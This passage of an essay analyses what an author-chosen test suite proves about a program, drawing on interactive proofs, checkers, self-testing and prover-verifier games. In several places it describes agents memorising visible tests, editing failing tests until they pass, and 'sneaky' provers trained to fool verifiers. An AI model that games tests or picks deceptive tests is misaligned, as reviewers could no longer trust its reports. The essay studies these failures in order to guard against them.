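The third assumption fails when an agent runs a suite, reads the failures, edits the program and runs the same suite again. Suppose the suite pairs 100 random years with their correct answers. An agent that has seen it could write a program that stores those 100 answers and returns "false" for every other year. The program would pass, and by the rule of three its failure rate would appear to be below 3%, but it would be wrong for about 24% of the years from 1 to 9999. A smaller repair, such as an exception for the one year that failed, causes a milder form of the same problem. Held-out tests avoid this, and researchers use them to measure how much passing the visible tests overstates success.

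Reusing the suite does less damage if the author learns only whether the whole suite passed. With at most k attempts, the chance that a program with a failure rate above p passes all n tests is at most k(1 − p)^n. The 95% limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about (3 + ln k)/n, so 20 attempts roughly double it. This bound holds because the author sees only "failed" before the last attempt and so cannot use the results to fit the program to particular inputs. It no longer holds once the author can see the inputs and expected answers.

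Drawing new inputs after every change solves the problem of memorised answers, but Littlewood and Wright point out that a system allowed enough attempts will eventually pass a test of 4,603 fresh demands, even if nobody fixes it. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, it needs about 100 attempts on average. They propose counting earlier failures. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must handle 5,635 further demands without failing, instead of the original 4,602. If it comes on the first demand, the system must handle 6,634. They do not allow for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault.

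Repairs also make the remaining faults harder to find. The version that treats no century year as a leap year has a failure rate of 0.25% instead of 0.75%, so testing it needs 1,197 random years for a 95% chance of catching the remaining fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe the same pattern in large systems, where frequent faults appear first. In one data set, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

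### Property-based testing

Property-based testing uses random draws in everyday programming. The tester states a property that should hold for every valid input, rather than listing inputs and answers, and a tool such as QuickCheck or Hypothesis generates many inputs and looks for a violation. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* that the tester has to supply the property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle.

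The choice of property and generator decides what such a test can find. This table gives the share of generated years for which "divisible by 4" violates four true properties of the calendar:

| Property | Years from 1601 to 2000 | Years from 1950 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is "true" or "false" | 0 | 0 |
| The answer is the same 400 years later | 0 | 0 |
| The answer agrees with a trusted calendar | 0.75% | 0 |
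| The 400 years starting with this one include exactly 97 leap years | 100% | 100% |

The first two properties never expose the fault, but the last exposes it at the first attempt, whatever year the generator produces, because the function always counts 100 leap years. After n passes on independent draws, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often the program violates the property on inputs from that generator. That rate may be very different from how often the program gives a wrong answer in use.

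A model that writes a program can also write the property and the generator, but both can be too weak. According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Vikram and colleagues found that the properties language models wrote were often trivial, such as a check that the result has the right type, or false for the function under test. Naziri and colleagues used two newer model-based tools to test ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated reports that others had filed after the models' training data ended, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest as real faults. These faults were in existing software, so the count doesn't measure how often a model's properties catch mistakes in its own new code.

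A reviewer can still get more from a delivered property than from a list of examples. Once the program is final, the reviewer can rerun the test with new random inputs, which takes little effort and exposes any program that has only stored the earlier answers. The property may also be easier to check than the code. For example, someone who cannot program can confirm from an almanac that 400 years contain 97 leap years, and can ask whether the generator covers the dates that matter.

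## How interactive proofs achieve soundness and why a delivered suite does not

Rerunning a property on new random inputs works because the author cannot know which inputs the reviewer will draw. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a general account of such checks in the interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989).

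An interactive proof is an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier about some claim. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has little computing power, follows fixed rules and can toss coins whose results the prover cannot predict. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The rules must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is a prover with whom the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3.
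- Soundness: if the claim is false, then for every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The values 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention, because repeating the exchange and taking the majority result can make both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

Soundness must hold against every prover, whereas completeness requires only one good prover. This includes provers who know the verifier's rules and look for a way around them, and provers who sincerely believe a false claim. The probability in the soundness condition comes from the verifier's own random choices, so the guarantee holds for each false claim separately, and the verifier doesn't need to estimate how often the prover lies or makes mistakes. In a code review, the author is the prover and the reviewer is the verifier.

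### Freivalds' check

Suppose the prover sends a matrix C and claims that it is the product of two known d × d matrices, A and B. Computing the product the ordinary way takes d³ multiplications. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a faster check. The verifier draws a column r of d random entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares that with Cr. This takes 3d² multiplications, which for d = 1,000 is three million instead of a billion.

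If C is right, the two columns always agree. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a short argument for the case where C is wrong. Then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say D_jk in row j and column k. The two columns agree only if Dr is zero in every row. In row j, Dr is the sum of D_jk·r_k and terms that do not involve r_k. With the other entries of r fixed, changing r_k from 0 to 1 changes this sum by D_jk, so the sum is zero for at most one of the two values. A wrong C therefore fails with probability at least 1/2.

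For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The prover sends a C with 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

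One round misses the error half the time, so twenty rounds with independent draws all miss it with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. The same bound holds for a matrix with only one wrong entry in a million.

If the prover chooses r and nothing else changes, it can pick (1, 0). Both sides then equal (19, 43), and the verifier accepts. If the prover picks (1, 0) every time, the verifier still accepts after twenty rounds or a million. The verifier's arithmetic is still correct, but the probability that it accepts this false claim has risen from one in a million to 1.

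The prover also has to commit to C before the verifier draws r. A prover who already knew r was going to be (1, 1) could send a matrix with the bottom row (44, 49), which is wrong in two places but still gives the right sum, 93.

Zhang and colleagues also work out an intermediate case. Suppose that in each round the verifier draws r at random with probability 1/5 and otherwise lets the conversation with the prover determine it, without revealing which kind of round it is. Only the random rounds contribute to the bound, so a wrong C passes each round with probability at most 0.9, and it takes 132 rounds instead of 20 to bring its chance of passing them all below one in a million.

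Their main subject is a human verifier, who makes mistakes. If a person carries out each check correctly with probability at least 0.9, the bound on the chance of accepting a wrong matrix in one round of Freivalds' check rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Over 20 rounds, that chance is still less than one in 100,000. But a single slip can make a correct matrix fail, and the chance of completing 20 rounds without a slip may be as low as 12%. Unless a computer does the arithmetic, more checks make the verifier less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one.

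### "Here are P and T; run T"

A delivered suite is also a protocol, though a very simple one. The author sends one message, which contains a program P, a test suite T, and the claim that P is correct. The reviewer makes no random choices, runs T on P, and accepts if every test passes.

The protocol is complete because a correct program passes any suite of valid tests. Its soundness error, the highest probability with which any author can get a wrong program accepted, is 1. If a program P is wrong on some input but right on another, x₀, the author can send P with the suite T = {(x₀, S(x₀))}. Since P(x₀) = S(x₀), P always passes and the reviewer accepts it.

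The single test in this suite is valid, and the proof does not depend on tampering or a flaky result. If a test's expected answer can be wrong, P can pass without being correct on any input, because the author can run P on any input where it finishes and record its output as the expected answer.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact example. The task is to write a function that decides whether an integer n is prime, and the only test checks that it returns "true" for 3. The one-line program `return n == 3` passes. It is also right about every number that is not prime. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, it is wrong only about the 24 primes other than 3, so its author could deliver it with a suite of 76 valid tests, all of which it passes.

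Asking for more tests only requires the author's program to be right on more inputs. A leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 is right for 9,924 of the years from 1 to 9999, so it could come with 9,924 valid, passing tests. Tests on non-century years alone can give it full line coverage and a perfect mutation score.

Wilf and colleagues call a fixed checking procedure sound if every program it accepts is an acceptable solution. A fixed test suite is therefore unsound if even one wrong program passes it. An author who chooses the suite after writing the program can choose one that the program passes, and such a suite exists for every wrong program that gives the correct output on at least one input. A prover who chooses r in Freivalds' check is in the same position.

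The result is about the worst-case author, and most authors don't search for tests that make their program look correct. When an ordinary author's suite passes, what the reviewer can infer depends on how the author selected the tests, and that inference is not a proof. The worst case still matters because an honest author who misunderstands the calendar can send the same four tests as a dishonest one.

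### Certificates of error and of correctness

A valid test that fails is a short certificate of error. It consists of one input and its right answer, and the reviewer can check it with a single run, whoever found the test. Model checkers, which exhaustively explore a system's states, produce the same kind of certificate. According to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a major reason they were widely adopted is that they can generate counterexamples.

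Correctness is a claim about all inputs, and not every correct program has a finite certificate of correctness that a computer can check. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever stops. Take any program Q, and write a function that, given a number n, runs Q for n steps and returns 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. The function always finishes, and it meets the specification "return 0 for every n" exactly when Q never stops. If every correct function had such a certificate, a computer could run Q while checking all possible certificates in order of length. Eventually either Q would stop or a valid certificate would turn up, which would decide whether Q stops and contradict Turing's result.

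Proving correctness is less hopeless when the inputs have a fixed size. A reviewer could in principle check that two circuits agree on all 2^64 inputs of 64 bits, but the full list of answers is too long to be a useful certificate. Shorter proofs often exist, and many automatic logic solvers can write them out. However, *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* notes that if all such claims were guaranteed to have reasonably short proofs, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

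A weak verifier can check more claims if it can interact with a prover. Adi Shamir proved that every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, and whether two circuits agree on every input is such a question. The verifier's work grows only polynomially with the size of the circuits, but the prover may need more computation than anyone can supply, so the theorem does not give reviewers a usable procedure. It does show that a sound check can be possible without a short written certificate, provided that the verifier can ask unpredictable questions.

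### Certifying one output at a time

Unpredictable questions alone are not enough for ordinary software. Freivalds' check catches any wrong matrix at least half the time, even if only one entry is wrong, but a random test of a leap-year function will usually miss a single wrong year. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem for a conference schedule that has to satisfy 100 requirements. An organiser who draws one requirement at random each time, and checks it correctly with probability at least 0.9, needs 332 passing checks to guarantee at most a 5% risk of accepting a schedule with a conflict, which is more work than going through all 100 requirements once.

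Efficient testing can therefore be sound only if the problem has some structure that makes errors easy to detect. One approach is to certify each output instead of the program.

Sorting is the standard example. A program receives a list a and returns a list b, which should contain the same numbers in increasing order. Checking that b is in order is easy, but checking that it contains the same numbers as a takes about as much work as sorting. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* therefore has the program return a third list, π, which states where in a each element of b came from. For the input (3, 1, 2), the output is (1, 2, 3) and π is (2, 3, 1). A small validator checks that b is in order, that each entry of π points to the right number in a, and that no position occurs twice. Suppose a faulty program returns (1, 1, 2). Any π that points to the right numbers must use position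 2 twice, so the validator rejects it. The validator rejects every other wrong output too, because no wrong output has a valid π.

This is soundness in the full sense, because it holds whatever the program does. The validator depends only on the specification of sorting, so experts can verify it once and it will work for every sorting program. It certifies only the runs that take place. A program that has sorted a million lists correctly may fail on the next, but the validator will catch the failure when it happens.

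Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced checkers, which need no extra output from the program P being checked. Mori and Itoh restate the definition in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. A checker for a function f is a fast randomised program that receives an input x and may call P as often as it needs. If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 2/3. If P(x) ≠ f(x), it outputs "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3. If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, either output is allowed. An output of "correct" therefore supports only the answer P(x), not the program as a whole.

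Freivalds' check is a checker for matrix multiplication. Another well-known one concerns graph isomorphism, the question whether two networks G and H are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Suppose P returns "different". The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, renames the nodes of the chosen network at random, and asks P whether the result is the same as G. If G and H really are different, a correct P answers "yes" when the coin chose G and "no" when it chose H. If they are the same, the renamed network looks alike in both cases, and P's answer matches the coin only half the time. After 20 rounds, a wrong "different" has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. (When P returns "same", the checker uses further calls to find the matching names, and then compares the networks directly.)

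The checker treats P as an untrusted prover, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote P. Someone still has to design a checker for each function. Mori and Itoh report that, under certain assumptions in complexity theory, some functions have no checker.

### Testing without expected answers

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found that for some functions, a reviewer can test a whole program without knowing any correct outputs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the method with the function that returns x's remainder after division by R. Remainders are linear, meaning that the remainder of x₁ + x₂ is the sum of their remainders, less R if that sum reaches R. The tester draws x₁ and x₂ at random, calls the program on x₁, x₂ and their sum, and checks that the three outputs satisfy this relation.

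A program that always returns 0 passes this linearity test, because 0 + 0 = 0. It fails a second test, which draws a random z and checks that the output for z + 1 is one more than the output for z, again modulo R. A program that usually passes both tests computes the right remainder for most inputs. Proving this is harder than running the tests, but the proof is needed only once for each kind of function.

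Integer multiplication needs only a version of the first test. Warmbrand reports that this test takes about 6,100 rounds of three multiplications each for a 1% chance of error. A program that is wrong on at least 1/16 of all pairs fails with probability at least 99%, and one that is wrong on at most 1/864 passes with probability at least 99%. Nothing is guaranteed between these two rates. A reviewer with a trusted source of products could catch a program of the first kind with the same confidence in 72 random tests, and the other rounds are needed because the test has no such source.

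Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld add a second step, self-correction, to get reliable products from a program that is wrong on at most 1/16 of input pairs. To multiply x by y, the corrector splits each number at random into two parts, has the program multiply the four pairs of parts, and combines the results. Each call then has uniformly distributed inputs, whatever x and y are, so all four products are right with probability at least 3/4. The corrector repeats the procedure with new splits and takes the most common answer. About 166 repetitions reduce the risk of a wrong product to one in a million.

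Dijkstra's multiplier was far too slow to test on every pair of inputs, but at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, the self-test takes about a second. The circuit might still multiply a critical class of pairs incorrectly, but the corrector does not rely on the circuit's direct answer for any particular pair. An attacker therefore gains nothing by always entering the same bad pair, unlike the attacker who always enters 1900 into the leap-year function. Each corrected product requires more than 600 multiplications.

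The guarantee holds only if the program's answer depends on nothing but its current input, as Mori and Itoh assume throughout. A program that counts its calls could answer correctly during the test and incorrectly afterwards. The reviewer can prevent this by running the program in a fresh, identical environment for every call.

### Polynomials at random points

The earlier deterministic test for polynomials needed d + 1 inputs for degree d. Testing with random inputs takes far fewer, and it also works well with many variables. If a nonzero polynomial has degree at most d, and the tester draws a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a set of m numbers, the polynomial is zero at that point with probability at most d/m. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton, Jacob Schwartz and Richard Zippel published versions of this result between 1978 and 1980.

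A tester can compare a program with its specification by checking whether the difference between them is zero at a randomly chosen input. Suppose a faulty function computes n(n + 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2) instead of the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. The difference is a polynomial of degree 3, so it is zero for at most three values of n. If the reviewer draws n uniformly at random from the integers between 1 and a million, one test misses the fault with probability at most three in a million. But an author who picks the inputs could test only 0, 1 and 2, and the faulty function would pass all three tests.

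Random checking saves more evaluations as the number of variables grows. Proving with certainty that two polynomials of degree at most 10 in 20 variables are equal takes at least about 30 million points. Checking one random point, with each coordinate a whole number from 1 to a million, has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a difference.

Freivalds' check is a special case. Each entry of Dr is a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of r, and drawing the entries of r from {0, 1} gives the bound 1/2. Drawing them from the integers between 0 and 999 gives 1/1,000, so two rounds are about as good as 20 rounds with {0, 1}. Many interactive proofs, including Shamir's, turn a claim about a huge number of cases into a claim about polynomials because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point. A false claim about a single case therefore shows up at nearly every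 random point.

Ordinary programs rarely behave like this. Adding one line that returns 0 when n is 123,456 breaks the degree bound, and the fault shows only at that input. Similarly, a payroll program may miscalculate one kind of overtime and get every other answer right. The reviewer can't make such a fault easier to find by using more randomness, and must either know something about the code or rely on a different kind of certificate.

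### Machine-checked proof as the contrast case

Like a test suite, a formal proof is delivered by the author with the program, and the reviewer only has to run a tool on it. But the author does not write the tool's rules, and the tool accepts only a valid argument that the program meets its formal specification on every permitted input. No choice of proof can therefore get a program accepted if it violates that specification.

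Wilf and colleagues use Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust that translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The result is sound relative to the specification if Verus and the solver work properly, but the method is not complete, meaning that Verus may reject a correct program. A theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that no tool for a general programming language can accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. Users therefore add hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, to help Verus verify correct programs.

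A reviewer has to judge whether the specification correctly describes what the program should do. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification should say that no number in the list is larger than the result and that the result occurs in the list. If the author leaves out the second clause, a function that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, passes the verifier. Similarly, an author who thinks that every fourth year is a leap year can write that rule as the specification and give a valid proof that a "divisible by 4" check meets it, even though the check wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

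The reviewer has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the task. This is usually less work than judging the program, and unlike a list of examples, the specification covers every input. The reviewer also has to check that the program's author has not turned off verification for any function. Verus has an attribute that makes it accept a function without checking its body. Wilf and colleagues use this attribute to test whether a specification is well formed, but in a delivered program it would remove the guarantee for that function.

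Their own application avoids the problem of intent because there is no user whose purpose the specifications could miss. One model invents the specifications, another writes programs with proofs, and the second model trains on the programs that Verus verifies. On a benchmark of 274 problems, the trained model solved 65.6% at the first attempt, compared with 31.8% when the training included unverified programs.

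Full proofs have taken a lot of work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a 1,000-line component of a compiler whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a person-year of expert effort. Making the component produce a certificate for each run took 200 lines and three person-weeks.

### Training a prover against a verifier

Most claims about software have neither a formal specification nor a convenient algebraic structure, so researchers have tried to train models to give answers that a weaker model can check more easily. In a prover-verifier game, one model learns to write answers that the other will accept, while the other learns to reject wrong answers.

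*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. In one task, the verifier decides whether an image contains a blue plus sign. It gets a reward for the right answer, while the prover gets one whenever the verifier answers "yes". The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. When the image had no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing spot it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

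In a theoretical analysis, Anil and colleagues compared eight arrangements, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. The stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound protocols in two of these arrangements. In both, the verifier commits to its way of checking before it sees the problem, and the prover then adapts to it. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. The author of a delivered suite has even more control than a prover that commits first, because the author also chooses the verifier's check.

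The experiments also showed that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, whereas those trained in the prover-verifier game resisted deception even when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised messages directly to fool it.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. A large model earned rewards for convincing a smaller verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the training had improved the model's ability to deceive as well as to explain.

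Kirchner and colleagues use a narrower definition of soundness than the one in interactive proofs. They first restrict it to provers from the same model family as the helpful one. In their experiments they relax it further and measure how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks. A low rate shows that these attacks rarely succeeded, but it doesn't bound how often a stronger model, or the same model with a longer search, could get wrong solutions past the verifier.

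The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid it by separating finding the answer from explaining it. A solver learns only to find correct answers. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, but must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

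The solver alone answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the solver combined with the translator answered 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee mention that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. The models were small and old by current standards, the problems were again school mathematics, and no people judged the rewritten solutions. The experiment suggests that checkable answers need not be less accurate, but it provides little evidence about how hard the final verifier is to fool. On that question, Kim and Lee report only that the sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round than in the first.

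### What a reward for informative tests would look like

A program with its tests could replace the written solution in such a game, but several obvious rewards would not make the tests informative. If the author is rewarded when its program passes its own tests, the easiest strategy is to write weak tests. If the reward depends on held-out tests, the program should improve, but the author gains nothing from delivering a strong suite. The correct leap-year function and one that only checks divisibility by 4 would still come with tests of the same four ordinary years.

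The reward has to favour suites that wrong programs fail. One way is to run each suite on many wrong programs by other authors, reward it for every one it exposes, and penalise it for any test that a correct program fails. The original four tests get no reward for the wrong program "divisible by 4", because it passes them all. Adding (1900, false) gets the reward, and adding (1900, true) incurs the penalty. The wrong programs should include some that an adversary wrote to pass typical suites, since a collection of simple mistakes would mostly reward tests for simple mistakes.

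This makes the author a better tester, but an author with a wrong program can still leave out the test that would expose it. To prevent that, a verifier has to judge the suite together with the program and reject suites that prove too little. In training, a sneaky author would earn a reward for each wrong program that passes its own suite and that the verifier accepts. The verifier would learn that a suite of four ordinary years does not distinguish wrong programs from right ones. A helpful author could then convince the verifier only by sending tests that a wrong program would fail, such as (1900, false).

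This works only if the verifier can tell that "false" is the right answer for 1900. Otherwise the sneaky author can send (1900, true) with its faulty function, and the two packages will look equally convincing. The verifier doesn't need to know how to write the program, but it must be able to judge individual expected answers or have a source that can. During training, someone must also know which programs are correct. Kirchner and colleagues used problems with known answers and left problems without them to future work.

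Even a successful verifier of this kind would have a measured error rate only against the models it was trained against, with no guarantee for others. Anyone relying on it would have to repeat the attacks whenever a new model started writing the programs.

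## What a reviewer may infer when the author chose the tests

A soundness guarantee must hold even for the worst possible author. A reviewer usually doesn't know the author, who is probably not trying to deceive anyone but may be wrong. A passing suite from such an author doesn't guarantee that the program is correct, but it may be a reason to trust the program more. The strength of that reason depends on how often the author's suite would have passed if the program were wrong.

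### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the program is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × Pr(pass given correct) / Pr(pass given wrong)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the pass changes nothing.

Suppose a reviewer believes that 70% of programs like this one are correct, and that correct programs always pass. The numerator is then 1, and the denominator is the share of wrong programs that the suite fails to catch. Of 1,000 such programs, 700 are correct and all of them pass. How many of the 300 wrong ones also pass depends on the suite:

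| Suite | Wrong programs that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of wrong programs | 15 | 20 | 98% |
| Catches 25% | 225 | 1.33 | 76% |
| Catches 14% | 258 | 1.16 | 73% |
| The author adjusts it until it passes | 300 | 1 | 70% |

The values 25% and 14% come from an experiment on hard faults and are only illustrations here. The catch rate has to be an average over the mistakes this author makes, because a suite that catches 95% of typing errors may catch few misunderstandings.

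A reviewer learns little when a program passes a weak suite, because it was likely to pass anyway. If a suite catches 25% of wrong programs, 925 of the 1,000 programs pass. The 75 that fail are all wrong, so a failure is much more informative than a pass, but much rarer. To go from 70% to 99% confidence that a program is correct, a reviewer needs a suite that catches about 97.6% of wrong programs.

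False oracles make some correct programs fail, which lowers the probability that a passing program is correct. If a fifth of the correct programs fail and the suite still catches 25% of the wrong ones, 560 correct and 225 wrong programs pass, and that probability is 71% instead of 76%. In an extreme case, a pass proves that the program is wrong. If the leap-year suite contains the false test (1900, true), every correct function fails it, but a reviewer who doesn't know that the test is false will take a pass as evidence that the function is correct.

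### Four kinds of author

A careful and independent author works out the expected answers from the specification without looking at the program's output, looks for inputs likely to cause trouble, such as 1900 and 2000, and reports every failure. Wrong programs then seldom pass, and the ratio may be as high as 20, as in the first row of the table.

An honest author may write the tests from the same misreading that produced the program, such as the belief that every fourth year is a leap year. The tests still catch slips, such as a 5 typed in place of the 4, but they pass any program that contains the misreading. Suppose half of the 300 wrong programs come from misreadings and the suite catches 95% of the others. Then 157.5 wrong programs pass on average, a correct program is 1.9 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, and a pass raises the probability that a program is correct from 70% to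 82%. Writing more tests from the same misreading hardly helps, because even if they catch every slip, the 150 programs with misreadings still pass and the ratio rises only to 2.

A third author is honest but drops or edits failing tests. Suppose an agent is told to finish with a passing suite. It writes the test (1900, false), sees it fail, and must decide whether the program or the test is wrong. Some failing tests are wrong, so the agent may change the expected answer to "true" in good faith. If it edits the test after every failure, all programs pass and the ratio is 1. If it edits the test after half of the failures and reports the rest, a suite that would have caught 95% of the 300 wrong programs lets through 157.5 of them, the same number as in the previous example.

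*Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) describes a similar practice in medicine. The head of a drug company gets disappointing results from a trial and orders the analysts to "slice and dice" the data until something positive appears. The analysts could probably have found something positive even if the drug were useless.

An author can also respond to a failure by repairing the program. Suppose 300 of 1,000 programs are wrong, the suite catches 75 of them, and the author successfully repairs 50 of those, which brings the number of correct programs to 750. If the author keeps working until every program passes, the final pass does not distinguish the 750 correct programs from the 250 wrong ones. The reviewer should raise the probability that a program is correct from 70% to 75% because this author tests and repairs, but should not raise it again because the program passed.

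A deceptive author knows or suspects that the program is wrong and selects tests that it passes. A correct program is then no more likely to pass than a wrong one. If one correct program in ten fails because of a false oracle or a flaky run, while deceptive authors make sure that wrong programs always pass, a pass lowers the probability that the program is correct from 70% to 68%.

A reviewer rarely knows which kind of author wrote the suite, and even a few wrong programs that are certain to pass limit what any pass can show. Let g be the share of wrong programs that are certain to pass, whether because of a misreading, an edited test or deception. A wrong program then passes with probability at least g, so a correct program is at most 1/g times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If g is 0.1, this ratio cannot exceed 10. Suppose the suite also catches 95% of the other wrong programs and passes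 every correct one. The ratio is then about 7, compared with 20 if g were zero, and a pass raises the probability that the program is correct from 70% to 94% instead of 98%.

### Reading the tests when the pass is certain

If the suite was certain to pass from the start, a reviewer learns nothing from the fact that it passed, but may learn something from the tests themselves. Each one records what the program returned for a particular input. If (1900, false) passes, then is_leap(1900) returned false, which rules out an implementation that only checks divisibility by 4. This is true even if the author deleted a hundred other tests before delivering the suite.

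The reviewer can compare these facts with the specification to see which possible mistakes they rule out. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the program is correct, a 15% chance that it treats every fourth year as a leap year, a 5% chance that it treats no century year as a leap year, and a 10% chance that it has some other mistake. The original four tests rule out neither of the first two mistakes, so the probability that the program is correct stays at 70%. Adding passing tests for (1900, false) and (2000, true) rules out both and raises that probability to 70/80, or 87.5%.

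This calculation assumes that authors who made one of the other mistakes are as likely to include these two tests as authors whose programs are correct. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the right answers for 1900 and 2000. A reviewer who only counts passing tests gets none of this information.

### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, bases her general theory of evidence on whether a test could have found a mistake. Under her minimum requirement, set out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a method's agreement with a claim is "bad evidence, no test" if that agreement was practically guaranteed and the method had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. Her stronger requirement, which appears in both that book and *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), is that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a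 test that would probably have revealed its flaws if it had any.

By this standard, the four original leap-year tests are no evidence that the function handles century years correctly, because none of them could have exposed a mistake there. They are a somewhat more severe test of a weaker claim, that the function separates years divisible by 4 from odd years. A function that always returned "true" would have failed on 2023, and one that always returned "false" would have failed on 2024. How well a suite tests a function depends on the claim being tested, so a reviewer should ask which claim a pass is supposed to support.

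Mayo illustrates the requirement with a scandal at Duke University. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins had developed a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Researchers normally check such a model on data they did not use to build it. A student reported that the team had removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the data for building the model separate from the data for checking it, the predictions were no better than chance. Potti replied that they had not used his method. An author who deletes failing tests makes the same mistake, because the remaining tests would pass whether or not the program works.

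Mayo distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they had tested the claim well, around 2012. Similarly, a strong model's record may give a reviewer good reason to believe its programs are 99% likely to be correct. If the model then writes a test suite that its program could not have failed, passing leaves that probability at 99%, and it would be a mistake to count the pass as a second reason for confidence.

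An advantage of severity is that it doesn't require a starting probability. But to judge how severe a test was, a reviewer must still know how likely the author's procedure was to reveal a mistake. For an unknown author, that probability is as hard to estimate as the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

### A missing test as bad news

Anyone who knows the century rule will notice that the original suite omits 1900. Economists have studied how a buyer should interpret this kind of omission by a seller.

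Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may stay silent, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and received a better price. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best by revealing the exact number.

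Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of information about a product but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than full disclosure would. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so the buyer's opinion cannot be too high on average either, and the salesman gains nothing by concealing information.

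For leap years, the author is the seller and the result for 1900 is one of the pieces of information. If the argument applies, a reviewer should treat the missing test as if the author had reported a failure. It applies only under certain conditions:

- The author knows the result for 1900, and the reviewer knows that the author knows it.
- The author cannot lie about the result, or the reviewer can check it cheaply.
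- Reporting the result costs almost nothing, and the reviewer can understand it.
- The reviewer can tell that something is missing.

The second condition is easy to meet because the reviewer can run the function on 1900 and look up whether it was a leap year. A reviewer who does this no longer needs to infer anything from the author's silence about 1900. The third condition holds for leap years but not for every program. Grossman mentions a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research a patient would need years of medical training to understand. A test of a tax calculation or a cryptographic function may be just as meaningless to its reviewer.

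The first condition fails if the author has never heard of the century rule and so is not hiding anything about 1900. The fourth fails if the reviewer has never heard of the rule. In his basic model, Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A reviewer cannot verify this from a finished suite, although a complete log of the author's test runs would at least show which tests failed and were then removed.

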